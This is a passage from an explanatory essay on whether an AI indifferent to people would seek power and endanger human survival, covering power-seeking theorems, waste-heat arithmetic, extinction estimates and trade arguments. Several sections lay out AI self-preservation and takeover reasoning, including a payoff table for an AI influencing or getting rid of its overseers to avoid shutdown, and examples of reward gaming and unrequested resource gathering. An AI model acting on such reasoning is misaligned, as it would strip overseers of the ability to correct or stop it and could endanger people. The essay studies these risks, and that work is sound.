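| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent, which dislikes only one outcome, will mainly try to rule that outcome out, while a hard-to-please agent, which likes only one, will try to make it more likely. Goals can be drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, in a way that makes most agents easily pleased or in a way that makes most hard to please, so no single ranking fits both cases.

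The disagreement disappears if an agent can get *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then expect a utility of 1, the maximum. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Convergence therefore predicts more about an AI that has a good chance of getting almost complete control than about one that lives among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can bring only a limited amount.

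The risk an agent would take to gain power also depends on what it can expect without it. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power gives the agent a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that expects a utility of 0.1 without trying would make the attempt if its chance of success was above 10 percent, while one that expects 0.99 would need a chance above 99 percent. Even a superintelligence might therefore not seek power if it was satisfied with its situation.

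### Biases and guarantees

Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would do, but he lets it care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A machine that calculates digits of pi, for example, might dislike pausing to collect more computers, even if they would help it find more digits. He assumes that every possible future is equally likely to please the agent, that each is as likely to please it more than average as less than average, and that we can't infer how much it likes one future from how much it likes another.

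On these assumptions, an agent that makes a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, even if the choice is between survival and destruction. Tarsney gets a different answer because he assumes that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Gallow treats a future with an idle machine as different from one without the machine, and the agent might prefer the second. Tarsney's assumption suits a machine that cares only about paperclips, since it would make none whether idle or destroyed, while Gallow's suits cases where we know nothing at all about what the machine wants.

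Gallow finds three biases when an agent has more than two options or will face further choices later. Each bias makes some choices more likely but does not make any choice certain.

- **Leaving less to chance.** When we average over many possible futures, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so an act with uncertain results is rarely the best of the available acts. It is rarely the worst either. Similarly, one die shows a six in 1 throw out of 6, but two dice average six in only 1 throw out of 36. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable one about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable one about 29 percent of the time.
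- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it take the first prize. Gallow finds that it is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If we draw its liking for each of the three possible futures independently and in the same way, the probability is 2/3, as with the hinges, nails and screws.
- **Keeping choices open.** An agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes and independent draws of the same kind, there is only a 10 percent chance that the first is its favourite, so it waits with probability 90 percent.

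Gallow did not find a general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. An agent may not know what it will do once it is more intelligent, so improving itself could leave more to chance. A preference for having future choices is also different from a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can either stop and live or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. It has eleven possible plans, since it can stop in any of the ten rounds or never stop. Ten of these plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow any of them will probably play at least once.

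Gallow assumes that how much an agent likes a future in which it plays four rounds has nothing to do with how much it likes one in which it plays three. This is an odd assumption, because most goals that people can describe aren't like that. A machine that wants digits of pi will like almost any future with a lot of digits in it and dislike almost any in which it dies early. If real agents tend to value similar futures similarly, survival and resources may matter more often than Gallow's results suggest.

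A bias can also be too small to matter. Gallow points out that a person who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an AI could be more likely to seek power than to pursue some other particular goal and still be unlikely to seek power. Tarsney replies, in effect, that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be alarming. He agrees, though, that his results don't establish such a probability for a real AI, whose goals come from training and not from a random draw. Researchers have since seen trained agents gather access and tools that nobody told them to gather, which is more direct evidence than any of these theorems can provide.

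### Goals that don't need more resources

An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy may have no use for more resources. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its intelligence or build a fleet of vans would delay the delivery.

But some goals that look easy to meet can never be met with complete certainty. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it may go on collecting resources to check. Suppose success is worth 1 point, the agent starts out 99 percent sure, and each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check is then worth 0.009 points, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. With no penalty for checking, the agent never has a reason to stop, but a penalty of 0.001 points per check makes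 it stop after one. A small penalty for using resources can therefore greatly reduce how much the agent uses, provided that the agent's own goals include the penalty.

Another idea, which the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956, is to build an agent that *satisfices*, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An agent that needed only a 95 percent chance of making its paperclips could stop at 99 percent without checking. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because the rule also allows the agent to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit, if that plan is good enough.

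An AI also has less reason to acquire resources when its goal has a deadline. An AI that has to book a hall by Friday gains nothing from a gold mine that starts to pay next year. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about its very next reward has no general tendency to prefer the choice that leaves more options open, because it has time to use only one of them. The hall-booking AI still has a reason to keep operating until Friday. It might also want more computers, if getting them took less time than they saved.

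Goals can also be about the agent itself. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, which would not try to collect them for their own sake. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself and which can do so at once, so it has no reason to survive. He also imagines an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want to press the other one instead. Pressing the left button now means giving up its present goal, so it has no reason to preserve that goal.

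The exact wording of such goals matters. An agent that wants to be off *now* can switch itself off and needs nothing else. An agent that wants to be off *for ever* could have a reason to keep running a little longer, so that it can gather enough resources to make sure nobody ever switches it on again.

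## How the pursuit of resources could endanger human survival

Premise 5 is that an AI would gather resources on a scale that threatens human survival, going well beyond harmless steps such as buying more computers. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two main reasons this could happen. An AI might use up the matter and energy that people live on, or it might kill people because they could build a rival to it. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would severely damage the climate as a side effect. Soares assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and agrees that showing real AIs would be this indifferent requires a separate argument.

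### Using what people live on

Living things contain energy that an AI could use. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If that is right, burning all the world's forests, animals and people would give an AI about as much energy as ten days of sunshine. This is a small, one-off gain for a machine that might run for centuries. Soares replies that the AI could use both sunlight and living things, as long as burning a forest yields more energy than it takes to collect the trees. He adds that even a slight head start could let the AI's space probes reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

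An AI seeking more energy could take the sunlight that people need to survive. The physicist Tom Murphy estimates on his blog, Do the Math, that covering all the world's land with solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 7,000 terawatts, roughly 350 times what people use today. (A terawatt is a trillion watts.) It would also leave nowhere to grow food. An AI could collect much more energy by surrounding the sun with solar panels, an arrangement physicists call a Dyson sphere. Soares points out that life on Earth would then freeze, even if the AI never touched anything on the planet.

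People have long been able to kill all the cows. Soares thinks they haven't because they can't yet make anything more useful out of the same materials. If laboratories learn to grow meat, he thinks the number of cows might collapse, as the number of horses did after the car was invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around, and an indifferent AI wouldn't feel that way about people. Rats, though, have survived with very little human affection, because killing every rat would take far more effort than it was worth. People might survive for the same reason, but only while they were too much trouble to remove.

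### Heat from industry

Soares said on Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Heat is the easiest side effect to calculate, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat.

1. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 70 percent of what reaches it. It stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount of heat into space. Murphy notes that the heat has no other way out.
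2. People use about 20 terawatts. As DSHR's Blog (2026) explains, energy from fossil fuels or nuclear fusion adds new heat, because it wasn't already part of the flow of energy from the sun.
3. If energy use rose 6,000-fold, to 120,000 terawatts, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat.
4. The heat that an object radiates goes up with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvins from absolute zero. To radiate twice as much, the Earth's temperature would have to rise by a factor equal to the fourth root of 2, which is about 1.19.
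5. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. A 19 percent rise would add about 54 degrees and bring it to 69°C.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, also use simple models to study how waste heat from ever-growing energy use could harm life on an Earth-like planet and eventually cost it its liquid water. A rise of less than 6,000-fold would have much milder effects:

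| Energy use | Compared with today | Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | The same | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 1,200 terawatts | 60 times | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 12,000 terawatts | 600 times | 10% | 7°C |
| 120,000 terawatts | 6,000 times | 100% | 54°C |

The first row shows why waste heat hardly matters at present. Today's global warming comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases, which trap heat. The conditions in the last row would kill nearly everyone, but many machines could keep working, since computer chips often run at 70°C or more.

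The calculation makes several simplifications:

- It leaves the greenhouse effect unchanged. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the surface would probably get even hotter.
- It gives the final temperature. The oceans would take decades or longer to warm up.
- It spreads the heat evenly over the planet, although some places would be cooler than others.
- It assumes that the energy doesn't come from sunlight. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.
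- It keeps all the industry on Earth. Factories in space could radiate their heat without warming the planet.

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its factories into space. An AI that was indifferent to people would do so only if it served its own goal, for example because space offered more sunlight or a hot planet made its computers harder to cool.

How fast industry could grow is also unclear. Human energy use has grown roughly tenfold per century, and at that rate a 6,000-fold rise would take about 380 years. UC San Diego reports Murphy's calculation that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water just beyond 400 years. Murphy meant this to show that energy use can't keep growing at its past rate, not as a prediction. But if an AI built factories that built more factories, and their energy use doubled every year, that energy use would rise 6,000-fold in less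 than 13 years.

People would notice industry expanding around them long before it killed them. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that they would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively. If he is right, industry could kill everyone as a side effect only if people had already lost the power to stop it. The side-effect argument then depends heavily on premise 6, that the AI could prevail.

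### People as a threat

Soares's other main reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The new one might threaten the first, even if people alone could not. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to stop every attempt, especially since people would try to evade the surveillance.

Christiano finds it believable that a fairly weak AI would kill people, either because it had no easier way to win a conflict or because it had threatened them to make them back down and then carried out the threat. He thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using almost no resources, so it would gain very little by killing them. He is more worried about several AIs fighting one another. If growing a few days faster than a rival would win an AI a much larger share of the world's resources, it might take things from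 people that it would otherwise have left alone. Soares doesn't expect long fights between AIs, because he thinks a single AI could quickly get too far ahead for others to compete.

A weak AI also has a good reason not to kill everyone. AI Impacts points out that current AI systems need electricity from power stations that people run, so an AI that killed everybody would soon stop working. The motive to kill is therefore strongest within a fairly narrow range of ability, where the AI can run power stations and chip factories by itself but is still weak enough for people to threaten it.

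In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives rough odds of human extinction, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over:

- about 15 percent from the growth of industry
- about 5 percent from the takeover itself, if the growth of industry doesn't cause extinction
- about 4 percent from AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them.

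He puts the total at around 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die on average. Industry may account for most of his estimate because an overheated planet has no safe places left, while a war can kill billions and still leave survivors in remote places. The argument doesn't cover the AIs in the last item, because they aren't indifferent.

Greenblatt's total is fairly low because he thinks most such AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He expects that AIs with effectively all the power and no such reason would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. He and Soares therefore largely agree about what a completely indifferent AI would do if it were already in charge.

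### The power to switch an AI off

Even without building a rival AI, people may be able to interfere with the existing one by switching it off or changing its goal. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls this power a veto and argues that it lowers the expected value of pursuing almost any goal. Suppose an AI's project, whether making paperclips or counting sand, is worth 100 points if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 percent chance that people will step in and reduce its value by 60 points. The project is then worth only 94 points on average.

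Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that an AI would have reason to protect itself and its goals. Clark adds the conditions for this claim and compares the AI's options. He assumes that the AI's goal takes time to achieve and doesn't depend on people being alive and well. He also assumes that the AI treats the goal as settled and doesn't expect to benefit from being corrected by people. Clark admits that the claim is almost true by definition under these conditions.

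An AI in this position could accept the risk, make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, influence the people in charge, or get rid of them. Its best choice depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and what happens if it fails. The figures below are made up and assume that people would shut the project down completely after a failed attempt to get rid of them.

| What the AI does | Assumptions | Average gain or loss compared with accepting the risk |
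|---|---|---|
| Influences the people in charge | Costs 0.5 points, has a 50% chance of saving 4 of the 6 points, and a 1% chance of provoking people into an intervention that costs 80 | +0.8 |
| Gets rid of people it needs | Has a 90% chance of success, but loses 20 points' worth of supplies if it succeeds | −22 |
| Gets rid of people it doesn't need | Has a 90% chance of success | −4 |
| Gets rid of people it doesn't need | Has a 99% chance of success | +5 |

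With these figures, getting rid of people is worse than doing nothing unless the AI no longer needs them and is more than 94 percent sure of success. Clark makes a similar comparison with companies and employees, which regulators and bosses can also stop. Companies and employees lobby, hide information and make themselves hard to replace, but they almost never try to eliminate the people in charge.

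Clark's argument is therefore a better reason to expect humans to lose control than to expect them to go extinct. An AI could avoid being switched off by persuading its overseers never to use the off switch, without killing anybody. Clark thinks even an AI whose goal is human welfare might do this, because influencing its overseers, who he estimates number about 20,000, could do very little harm to the welfare of eight billion people.

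Clark also had eight AI models from different companies work through the argument. He described the premises without mentioning any published work on the subject and asked each model ten times what followed. Of the 79 answers he received, 76 stated that possible human intervention lowers the chance of reaching the goal, and 60 stated that the AI has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models reached the full conclusion in most of their answers. The models can evidently follow the argument, but Clark notes that their answers are not evidence about any goals of their own.

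He similarly concedes that the argument itself shows which way the incentive points but not how strong it is, and that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Hardware failures and rival AIs also threaten almost any goal, and may threaten it more than people do. If an AI behaves well, people have little reason to interfere with it, so it gains almost nothing by weakening their control.

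An AI's incentive to disable its off switch can reverse if it is unsure what its goal should be. Clark cites the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an AI treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence that its plan is bad. Suppose the AI assigns a 70 percent chance to its plan gaining 10 points and a 30 percent chance to its losing 20. If it goes ahead, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If a person who knows whether the plan is good can stop a bad one, the expected score is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points, so the AI has a reason to keep the off switch working. This advantage shrinks if the person often makes mistakes, or if the AI can learn whether the plan is good in some other way.

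An AI that is certain of its goal might also value human control if it expects people to catch mistakes in its work. Clark suspects that AIs that treat their goals as settled are more common, but he calls this a conjecture.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that arguments about resources and power often run three different claims together:

- **Goal realization.** Some things, such as money, would help agents achieve many different goals.
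- **Goal pursuit.** Many intelligent agents would probably try to get these things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** Many intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim supports the conclusion that AI is likely to be catastrophic. Even that isn't quite enough to establish premise 5, because people could lose control and still survive.

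Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps between the claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people try to earn money, far fewer would commit a serious crime for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks so few try to rule the world partly because most people don't find it very appealing. He says that anyone who wants to show that AIs would be different has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

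Defenders of the argument often answer that AIs will be misaligned. Thorstad points out that some misalignment is harmless, such as an AI caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to endanger human survival.

Suppose people want an AI to count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points, and seizing control would let the AI make extra paperclips worth 10,000 points. If flawed training makes it count the loss as 900,000 points, it will still leave people in control. It would seize control under *catastrophic underweighting*, where it counts the loss as much too small, perhaps 5,000 points. It would also seize control under *rapid swamping*, where it counts the loss correctly but values paperclips so highly that the extra ones are worth two million points.

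Thorstad then considers whether the known problems with training could make an AI this badly misaligned.

The goal or score an AI is given may not capture what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test more treatments. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of this kind. One system lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

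Thorstad replies that these problems arise when engineers have to express a goal as a simple formula. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider giving everyone tumours if it were a superintelligence with Russell's goal. Its answer was no, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

An AI can learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One AI learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. When it was put where trees were scarce, it kept cutting them down as fast as it could until the forest was gone. Thorstad answers that this was a very simple system. He expects a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge to make fewer and smaller mistakes of this kind.

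Engineers can't easily see what goals a trained AI has, and an AI with bad goals might hide them. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will escape notice. But the difficulty of detecting goals only explains how a terrible goal could remain hidden. Defenders of the argument also have to explain why training would produce one.

Thorstad's reply to the cancer example relies on what GPT-4o wrote in a chat, which is weak evidence of what an AI would do. Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude that good behaviour learned in chat may not carry over when a model acts by itself with software tools. Thorstad is right that no known training error comes close to a catastrophe, but no AI system so far has been able to disempower humanity, so we could hardly have seen an error on that scale.

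Thorstad also uses an example to argue against treating the number of harmful things an AI could do as evidence that it is likely to do harm. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

### An agent with no scruples

Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, but premise 5 assumes that premise 2 is true, and an AI without any concern for people has no such scruples. Suppose a robber with no conscience expects to get $1 million from a bank. If he has a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing $5 million, his average result is 0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million, a gain of $400,000, so he goes ahead. If the chance is 20 percent, he loses $200,000 on average, so he stays home. Only the risk can deter him, and Thorstad's example removes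 it by supposing that Thorstad could get away with the robbery. The example is therefore much less convincing when the agent is completely indifferent.

Part of his objection still applies, because an AI with no scruples may not want enough resources to endanger everybody. An AI that needed only 60 times today's energy use would warm the planet by less than one degree through waste heat. It might ruin many people's lives, but its waste heat wouldn't make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that wanted 6,000 times today's energy use could make the Earth uninhabitable if it kept its industry here. Indifference removes one reason to stop, but how much the AI takes still depends on its goal, on what it would have to give up for each extra unit and on whether anyone can resist.

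An open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, comes closest to justifying Thorstad's last claim. An AI with such a goal always has a use for more energy. If it is completely indifferent to people, even a small gain would be reason enough to kill everyone on Earth, provided that it no longer needed them and ran little risk by harming them.

Thorstad's argument about training errors is also an objection to premise 2. An AI that gives people no weight is an extreme example of what he calls catastrophic underweighting, and he doubts that training will produce such an AI. This doubt should lower the probability of premise 2 but not of premise 5, which already assumes an AI with no concern for people.

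## Reasons an indifferent AI might leave people alive

An AI that doesn't care about people could still leave them alive, because it might gain almost nothing, or lose a great deal, by killing them. Some arguments for this apply even to a completely indifferent AI, while others work only if the AI cares about people a little or still needs them.

### The price of sunlight

An AI that surrounded the sun with solar panels could leave a gap, so that the Earth still got its sunlight. The gap would be tiny. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the total is therefore:

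- πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² = about 4.5 × 10^−10

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big* that giving up a tiny share of one's resources is still a loss. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and one part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. He won't send you $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. If he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend the money on far more than 2.2 billion things.

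Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But he chose causes that mattered to him. Even though he can afford to give, he still needs a reason to. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works against people who argue only from the size of the solar system.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. He expects this because of how companies behave. He argues that if OpenAI's new AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs, but a company could make a fortune from an AI that wanted far less than all the sunlight.

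Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks keeping people alive would mostly slow the AI down, rather than deprive it of sunlight, because it would have to build its industry more carefully. He guesses the delay at less than a month, and the resources lost to it at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, and storing digital copies of their brains would take the least. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion people therefore need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI with only a slight reason to keep people alive might put them in a shelter and use the rest of the planet.

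### A very small amount of kindness

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would willingly spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilization that made it.

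This argument applies only to an AI that cares at least slightly about people, not to a strictly indifferent one. In the earlier example of a machine that could build on a town's farmland or in the desert, sparing the town meant losing 10 of 1,000 paperclips, so the machine did it only if its weight on human welfare was above 0.2. If the loss were a billionth of the 1,000 paperclips, any weight above one in 50 million would be enough. A weight of zero would never be enough, however small the loss. Christiano also acknowledged that an AI might slightly prefer people dead.

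Soares answered that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. He also doubts that a little kindness is much easier to produce than a lot, because the AI would have to care about the right thing. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling people, but that it might then replace people with a version it liked better. People who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

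An AI that cared what people wanted would notice that they objected to being replaced. Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect boundaries. Such an AI wouldn't create people if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already existed. Either attitude would protect people better than a general liking for human-shaped things. Nobody knows which of these three attitudes, if any, training would produce.

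Slight caring can also fail to turn into slight spending. One of Greenblatt's critics compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper doesn't spend 1 percent of the budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and sparing the Earth would cost it one of them:

- If each galaxy is worth 1 point and the Earth's survival is worth 0.01, the AI takes the extra galaxy.
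- If the AI gains 1 point each time its resources double, one galaxy in a billion is worth only about 0.0000000014 points, so it spares the Earth.

Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. He pointed out that hardly anyone, even among people with fairly utilitarian views, would kill everybody on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is true of people, but an AI whose score only counts paperclips would make that trade.

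### Rewards from other civilizations

A completely indifferent AI might still spare people if it thought someone else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens, or AIs that aliens built, and they might trade for living humans or refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a civilization that would give it the equivalent of 1 percent of its resources in return for humanity's survival. The expected reward is 0.000001 × 0.01, or one part in 100 million of its resources, which is ten times the most Greenblatt thinks it would have to use to spare people.

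Such small chances can support almost any conclusion. Other aliens might want people dead, or pay more for a frozen specimen than for a living population. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but most people would not call that surviving.

Greenblatt's figures are all rough guesses. He first estimated an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own values or from hope of a reward, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. It might fail because the AI was impatient, made a mistake or had to keep up with a rival. Together these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to devote even a ten-billionth of their resources to keeping people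 alive at about 35 percent. He put the chance that hope of a reward would persuade them to devote that much at about 75 percent, provided that they cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

### Trade

People might also survive by being useful. The economist David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage* holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose an AI's robot and a person can each make computer chips or chairs:

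| | Chips per day | Chairs per day | Chips given up for each chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at making both chips and chairs, but the person gives up fewer chips to make a chair. In a day, the person can make either one chip or ten chairs. If they trade at half a chip per chair, the person can sell ten chairs for 5 chips, which is 4 more than they could have made themselves. The AI would have given up 10 chips to make those chairs, so it is 5 chips better off each day.

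The law doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. The AI will never pay more than 1 chip for a chair, so the person can earn at most 10 chips a day. Suppose the field that grows the person's food could earn 20 chips a day as a site for solar panels. If the person rents the field, the AI can outbid them for it, and they starve even though the AI never breaks a contract.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, explains why this could happen to most workers. AIs that can do any job add to the supply of labour. Companies can build more machines for the extra workers, but they can't build more land. In a simple model in which land accounts for a tenth of production, multiplying workers and machines by 1,000 halves wages unless technology improves. Better technology could keep wages up for a long time, but Barnett thinks it must eventually reach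 physical limits. He guesses a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Econlib describes a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker's skills, so someone whose daily work could be done with a dollar's worth of computing would earn a dollar a day.

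The law also doesn't establish that trade is better than theft. If the person *owns* the field, the AI can gain 5 chips a day by trading, or 20 by taking the land. Even if it loses 1,000 chips in seizing the land, it comes out ahead of trading after 67 days. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law doesn't imply Europeans would have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. Ricardo's arithmetic also assumes that both parties go on existing, whereas owners sent horses to glue factories once the animals' work was worth less than their hay.

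Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without demonstrating it, that an AI would use fewer resources by stealing people's land than by trading for it. People fight back when someone tries to kill them, so the AI would also need the resources to fight a war. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that he expects a superintelligence to develop technology that lets it kill people easily. The law of comparative advantage can't settle this disagreement, because it compares trading with being left alone, not with theft.

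### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replied in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that people don't hire ants because nobody can tell an ant what the job is or what it pays, not because ants are weak or useless. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. They could also clear pipes, inspect foundations and look for smoke inside walls.

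An AI could talk to people, so it could bargain with them in a way people can't with ants. Even a useless creature can bargain if it understands the words "go over there and we won't kill you". Grace concedes, though, that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to an AI than talking ants would be to people.

Soares wrote his post partly in response to this discussion. He thinks a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay. Grace's reply is therefore most convincing for the period before that. She suggests that period could be long, because an AI might become very powerful well before it could do every human job.

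### When stealing doesn't pay

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, modelled an AI that gives human welfare no weight, wants ever more resources and is stronger than people. In his example it wants zinc, which people produce. He considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before:

1. **People can punish theft.** The AI buys zinc, provided that punishing it costs people less than letting it steal.
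2. **People can't punish it, but they can move to a rival AI.** The AI takes a moderate share, because people would leave if it took everything.
3. **People can't leave.** The AI takes a moderate share because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.
4. **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

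The third case depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose it can either take zinc worth 60 points every year, or take everything, which yields 100 points in the first year and 20 in each later year. Let δ be the value it now places on a point it will receive a year from now.

- Moderate share: 60 / (1 − δ)
- Everything: 100 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, a moderate share is worth 600 points and taking everything is worth 280, so the AI holds back. If δ is 0.3, a moderate share is worth about 86 points and taking everything about 109, so it takes everything. With these numbers, it holds back whenever δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software doesn't die of old age. He also warns against a proposal to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future, since a short-sighted AI would have more reason to plunder.

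Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave and the AI is impatient. But the AI in his model can only trade with people, rob them or ignore them. Suppose it can also replace them, taking 100 points in the first year and then running its own mines on their land for 80 points a year. With δ at 0.9, this is worth 100 + 0.9 × 80 / 0.1, or 820 points, more than the 600 it gets from a moderate share. Patience then hurts people, because a patient AI is more willing to invest in their replacements.

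Thompson believes an AI would still have reason to keep people, because it could use its own computing for harder work and leave the zinc to them. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it overlooks the land and energy people use. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but doesn't explain what they could offer it.

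Relations between animal species offer a more hopeful precedent. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves catch rodents instead of baby monkeys. The monkeys may tolerate the wolves because they keep other predators away. People protect honeybees, which pollinate their crops, and swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, and many equilibria between strong and weak species are peaceful. Greater power makes a nuisance easier to avoid as well as easier to wipe out, so it doesn't by itself favour killing.

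These examples show that a much stronger species doesn't always destroy a weaker one, but they are a poor guide to how often an AI would. People depend on bees for food and on plankton for much of their oxygen, while an AI would need neither. Most sea creatures also live where people have no wish to build. Rainforest animals, which live on land that farmers want, have done much worse.

### Whether the AI could win

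An AI that might lose a fight has a reason to cooperate even if people have nothing to sell. Premise 6 is that the AI could prevail against people who tried to stop it. Until that is true, it has to weigh what it would lose if it failed. The better it does under human control, the more certain it has to be of winning before a fight makes sense.

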